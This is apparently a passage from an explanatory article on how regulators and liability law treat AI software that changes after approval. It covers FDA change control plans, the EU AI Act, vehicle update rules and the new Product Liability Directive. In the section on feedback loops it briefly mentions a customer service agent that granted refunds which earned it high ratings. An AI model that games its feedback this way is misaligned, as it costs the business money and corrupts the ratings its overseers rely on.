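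An owner could also approve a class of small, reversible changes in advance, as some regulators do. People could then concentrate on changes that send messages, spend money or alter stored data. They should also review any change to the boundary or the tests, because a mistake there could let through many bad updates that nobody would review individually.

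## What does the law ask of software that changes after approval?

Some products need a regulator's approval before anyone may sell them. The regulator bases its decision on tests of one version, so if the software keeps learning, people may soon depend on a version that no regulator has examined. Requiring a new approval for every update would prevent this but delay every improvement. Regulators in the United States and Europe have therefore begun to approve a range of changes in advance.

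Most self-evolving software, such as a coding agent or a web shop's assistant, doesn't need approval before it goes on sale. Approval rules mainly cover medical devices, vehicles, machinery and software used for sensitive decisions such as hiring, while liability law covers far more products.

### Approving a plan instead of a version

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices. *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, explains that a manufacturer normally needs a new application each time it significantly modifies a device. However, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its first application. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without applying again.

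According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely effects. Suppose a company sells a program that marks chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads them first. Scanners differ, so the company wants to retrain the program on each hospital's own images. Its plan might contain the following:

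1. **Planned changes.** The company may retrain the program up to four times a year. The program will still read only adult chest X-rays, look only for collapsed lungs and leave the diagnosis to the radiologist.
2. **Method.** Three radiologists label the images, and the company keeps a set of test images out of the training. A new version must find at least 90% of collapsed lungs overall and at least 85% on each type of scanner, without raising more false alarms than before.
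3. **Assessment of effects.** Retraining may help with the hospital's new scanners but make the program worse on the portable ones used for its sickest patients. The method therefore tests each type of scanner separately.

Suppose the test set contains 400 X-rays with a collapsed lung, and the retrained version finds 372 of them, or 93%. Of the 40 that came from portable scanners, it finds only 32, or 80%. The company can't release this version, even though its overall rate is good enough. The company keeps the old version running and doesn't need to ask the FDA to do so. If a later version passes every test, the company can install it without a new application.

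However, the plan can let through a version that falls short of its standard if the tests are too small. With 40 images, a version that really finds 80% of collapsed lungs will score 85% or more about 29% of the time. If the company tested four such versions a year, each on fresh images, there would be about a 74% chance that at least one passed the portable-scanner test. A regulator therefore has to examine the plan's statistics as carefully as its list of changes.

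The company would have to submit a new application before the program could read CT scans, look for pneumonia as well, or report without a radiologist. It would generally have to do the same to relax the 85% rule, because that would change the plan itself.

The guidance allows software to update automatically, and to update differently at different hospitals, if the plan specifies this. A device could in principle retrain, test and update itself overnight, but in the X-ray example three radiologists would still have to label the images first.

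The guidance explains what a plan should contain but gives no evidence of how well devices have performed under one. There is also little experience with medical software that evolves by itself. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 300 studies of medical agents, describes self-evolution as still an aspiration. Existing plans therefore probably deal mostly with retraining by engineers.

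### When a changed system counts as new

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. In some cases, an outside body carries out the assessment.

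A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan for and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. *Recital 128*, one of the Act's explanatory passages, says that changes in how a continually learning system works don't count as substantial if the provider settled them in advance and the first assessment covered them. This is much like the FDA's approach, although the Act doesn't set out a three-part plan.

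It is often unclear which changes are substantial. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2026) illustrates this with a retailer that uses AI to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using the system to judge existing staff for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings, the change is probably substantial. Even routine-looking retraining on the last twelve months of applications could make the ranking less accurate for some groups. If the vendor switches to a newer language model, the answer depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated. Providers therefore have a reason to describe their systems broadly at the start, which means more work before the first sale but fewer assessments later. CERRE is a think tank, and its members Apple and Microsoft were among those that supported or contributed to the series that includes the paper.

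None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that companies lacked technical standards for how to comply. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

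The amendments also narrow which systems count as high-risk. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that software used only to improve a product's performance or convenience is no longer a "safety component", unless its failure would endanger people. A program that learns to make a machine run more efficiently may therefore fall outside these rules.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Other owners therefore have a reason to leave an old system unchanged, even as it becomes outdated, to avoid the cost of an assessment. The people it affects would then go without the Act's protections.

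### Systems that learn from their own mistakes

The AI Act has a separate duty for high-risk systems that keep learning. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop, and developers must also take suitable measures against any loop that remains.

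The X-ray program could easily create one. Suppose it marks 90 of every 100 collapsed lungs. Radiologists confirm all 90, but they read the unmarked images more quickly and notice only five of the other ten. The five they miss enter the next training set as healthy lungs, so the new version learns to overlook similar cases. If the test images are labeled the same way, the program's score may rise. The hospital could reduce this risk by having radiologists read a random sample of images without seeing the program's marks.

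The Act gives no figure for how much reduction is enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's rules on robustness and security. The duty also doesn't cover most of the software that has shown this problem. For example, the customer service agent whose refunds earned it high ratings was in such a loop, but ordinary customer service isn't a high-risk use.

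### Approving the way a manufacturer makes updates

UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, governs updates to vehicle software in the EU, Japan and other places that use the UN's system of vehicle approvals. An authority first inspects a manufacturer's procedures for developing, checking and recording updates, and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must work out whether the change affects anything that the vehicle's approval covers.

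A new colour scheme for the music player would normally need no further approval, but if an update changes how the brakes work, the manufacturer has to ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. Inspectors can check which version a car is running by using the approved software's identification numbers. The regulation also requires a form of rollback, so that if a wireless update fails halfway, the car can return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

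These rules can work well when a manufacturer collects experience from many cars, trains a new version and sends it out. They fit less well if each car learns by itself, because Regulation 156 defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version. A car that adjusted its own braking program while driving would receive no package, and the manufacturer would have no single version to check before the change took effect.

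### Changes that nobody can list in advance

Approving a range of changes works for the X-ray program because its purpose stays the same and the same tests can be used on every version. An agent that writes its own tools is harder to approve, since neither the company nor the regulator can assess a tool that nobody has thought of yet. According to CERRE, a system may need a new assessment if it gains functions that let it use external tools and act more independently. Self-evolving agents often make this kind of change.

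A company can describe "retraining on similar images" in one sentence and get it authorised, even though changes to a model's weights are the hardest to trace and reverse. A new tool may fall outside the plan even if it is only a few lines of code that any engineer can read.

A general-purpose agent might also move into a high-risk use that nobody set it up for. If a company gives one to all its staff, for example, the agent might begin comparing job applicants as part of a larger task. CERRE points out that such a system usually has no first assessment with which to compare its later behaviour. It is also unclear who would be responsible for the change in use.

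Even changes that stay within an approved range can do harm in combination. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a later one uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor releases an update, allowed by its plan, that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system is still tuned to the old estimates, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse.

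Small updates can also add up to a large change. A fixed minimum, such as the X-ray program's 90%, keeps performance from falling below that level, but only on what the test measures. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically review whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it admits that this would mean more work for companies.

The FDA argues that its plans let manufacturers improve devices step by step while still giving the agency reasonable assurance that the devices are safe and effective. Regulators can add that a manufacturer may still make unlisted changes by submitting them for review, as it would without a plan. This is a good answer for a device with one narrow job, where most useful changes are predictable. It is much weaker for an agent whose main advantage is making changes nobody predicted, because nearly all of its valuable updates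 would have to wait for review.

Another option is to regulate what the software can do, whatever it learns. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, covers control systems with "self-evolving behaviour". Such a system must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Like the Simplex architecture and an owner's evolution boundary, these limits don't require a list of future changes in advance. They suit a robot arm, which engineers can confine to a marked area. A similar limit would be much harder to write for medical advice, where the harm depends on the patient.

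### Who is liable for what a product learns?

A product can injure someone even if every update followed an approved plan. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. According to the directive's explanatory text, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes.

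Suppose a robot lawnmower learns from its owner's garden and, after six months, finds a shorter route across a footpath, where it injures a child. Under the 1985 directive, the manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it first sold the mower. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software or updates under the manufacturer's control, or if the manufacturer failed to supply an update needed for safety.

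The directive covers individuals for injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It wouldn't compensate a shop for refunds that its agent wrongly granted, so the shop would have to rely on its contract with the supplier or on other law. The injured person must still prove the defect, the harm and that one caused the other. But a court can presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

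Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product, and according to the explanatory text, continuous learning can amount to such a modification.

Manufacturers keep one defence that could matter a great deal for self-evolving software. They usually aren't liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under their control, though EU countries may limit this defence. The lawnmower's manufacturer might argue that nobody could have predicted the new route. The family could reply that everyone knew the mower might learn something dangerous, and that the manufacturer should have kept it off footpaths whatever it learned. Courts haven't yet decided how the defence applies to behaviour that a product learns after sale. Because courts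 can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, the result may depend on whether the manufacturer recorded which version the mower was running and what had changed.
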